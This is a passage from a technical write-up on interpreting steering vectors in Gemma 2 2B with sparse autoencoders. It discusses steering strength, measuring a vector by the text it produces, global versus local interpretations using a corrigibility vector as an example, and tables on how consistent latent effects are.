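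A sensible strength lies between these extremes, and it varies between vectors because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Chalnev and colleagues scale each vector separately so that steering with it raises the model's loss by 0.5. Vectors scaled this way disturb the model about equally, but they can move its activations by different amounts. Decomposing the result at two or three strengths up to that point would show which latents depend on the strength.

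### Reading a vector from the text it produces

Chalnev and colleagues steer Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, generate short completions, then run the finished text through the model again without steering and encode its activations at the same layer. They do the same with unsteered text and take the difference in average latent values. The SAE therefore encodes activations that the text produces, without the vector added to them. These activations may still be unusual if steering has ruined the text.

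This method measures a vector's effects, which can differ from its contents. In one example, a latent fires on months when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write years. The latents whose activations increased most included ones for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year. The month latent was not among the top ten, so a researcher who saw only this list would not guess that the vector was the month latent's decoder direction.

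The largest increase, more than three times the next largest, was in a latent that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Latents that fire often can dominate this kind of measurement, as they do when researchers subtract codes.

Steering with a vector aimed at London produced text about the city at moderate strengths, but at very high strengths the completions were all about fashion shows and art exhibitions there. Interpreting the vector at that strength would make fashion and art look like major parts of it.

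Many users care about a vector's effects on generated text. These effects depend partly on what later layers do, and a sparse autoencoder's feature activations at the steering layer cannot show that. However, interpreting a vector from its effects on text can miss confounds, as can other methods that interpret vectors through steering.

### Can one interpretation hold for every activation?

Mayne and colleagues ask whether a steering vector can have a "global" interpretation, which holds whatever activation the vector is added to, or only a "local" one, which applies to activations with certain characteristics. Their argument concerns latents with opposed dictionary directions. A vector that points against one of these latents reduces it if it is active, but may activate the opposing latent if it is not. In the corrigibility example, the vector could reduce latent 14004 on one prompt and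 activate latent 3517 on another. If the two latents affect the model differently, neither interpretation holds for every activation. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

One objection is that the same vector is added to every activation, so a single list of its parts at that layer could be correct in every context, even if the parts' effects varied. This seems right for checking whether a corrigibility vector contains a direction for computer science, but the list doesn't help predict what the vector will do on a new prompt.

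For that second purpose, there is evidence that effects vary a lot, though it concerns single latents rather than contrast vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed a latent from the SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts where it was active in Gemma 2 2B, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If the latent had a consistent effect, these changes would point in roughly the same direction.

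The first tests used three types of SAE and examined latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. The table counts the latents with at least eight usable contexts. "A few directions" means the changes, or their variation around an average, mostly fit within a small number of dimensions.

| Type of SAE | Latents tested | Effects in a few directions | Effects in one consistent direction |
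|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 14.0% | 5 latents |
| TopK | 1,167 | 36.3% | 14 latents |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 30.3% | 6 latents |

Only 25 of the 10,632 latents had a single consistent direction. The researchers also selected 239 latents that were active on almost every example of tasks such as copying a word, following a made-up rule or translating, and only three of these had a consistent direction. That is less surprising, since a latent that helps with copying should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

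These counts probably exaggerate the inconsistency. The analysis scales each change to the same length, gives every context equal weight, and includes any effect larger than numerical zero. Where a latent has little effect, the direction of that effect may be close to random. The test also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas steering usually aims at one behaviour. A vector could reliably make a corrigible answer more likely while shifting thousands of other tokens in ways that depend on the prompt.

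Contrast vectors may have more consistent effects than single latents, because averaging over many prompts favours what works across them, and researchers tend to keep the vectors that steer well. But the prompts behind a vector are often narrow, and the corrigibility vector's effect on multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to its effect in ordinary conversation. Running the before-and-after comparison on both kinds of text, at the same steering strengths, would show which latents respond in both settings and which respond only on multiple-choice questions.
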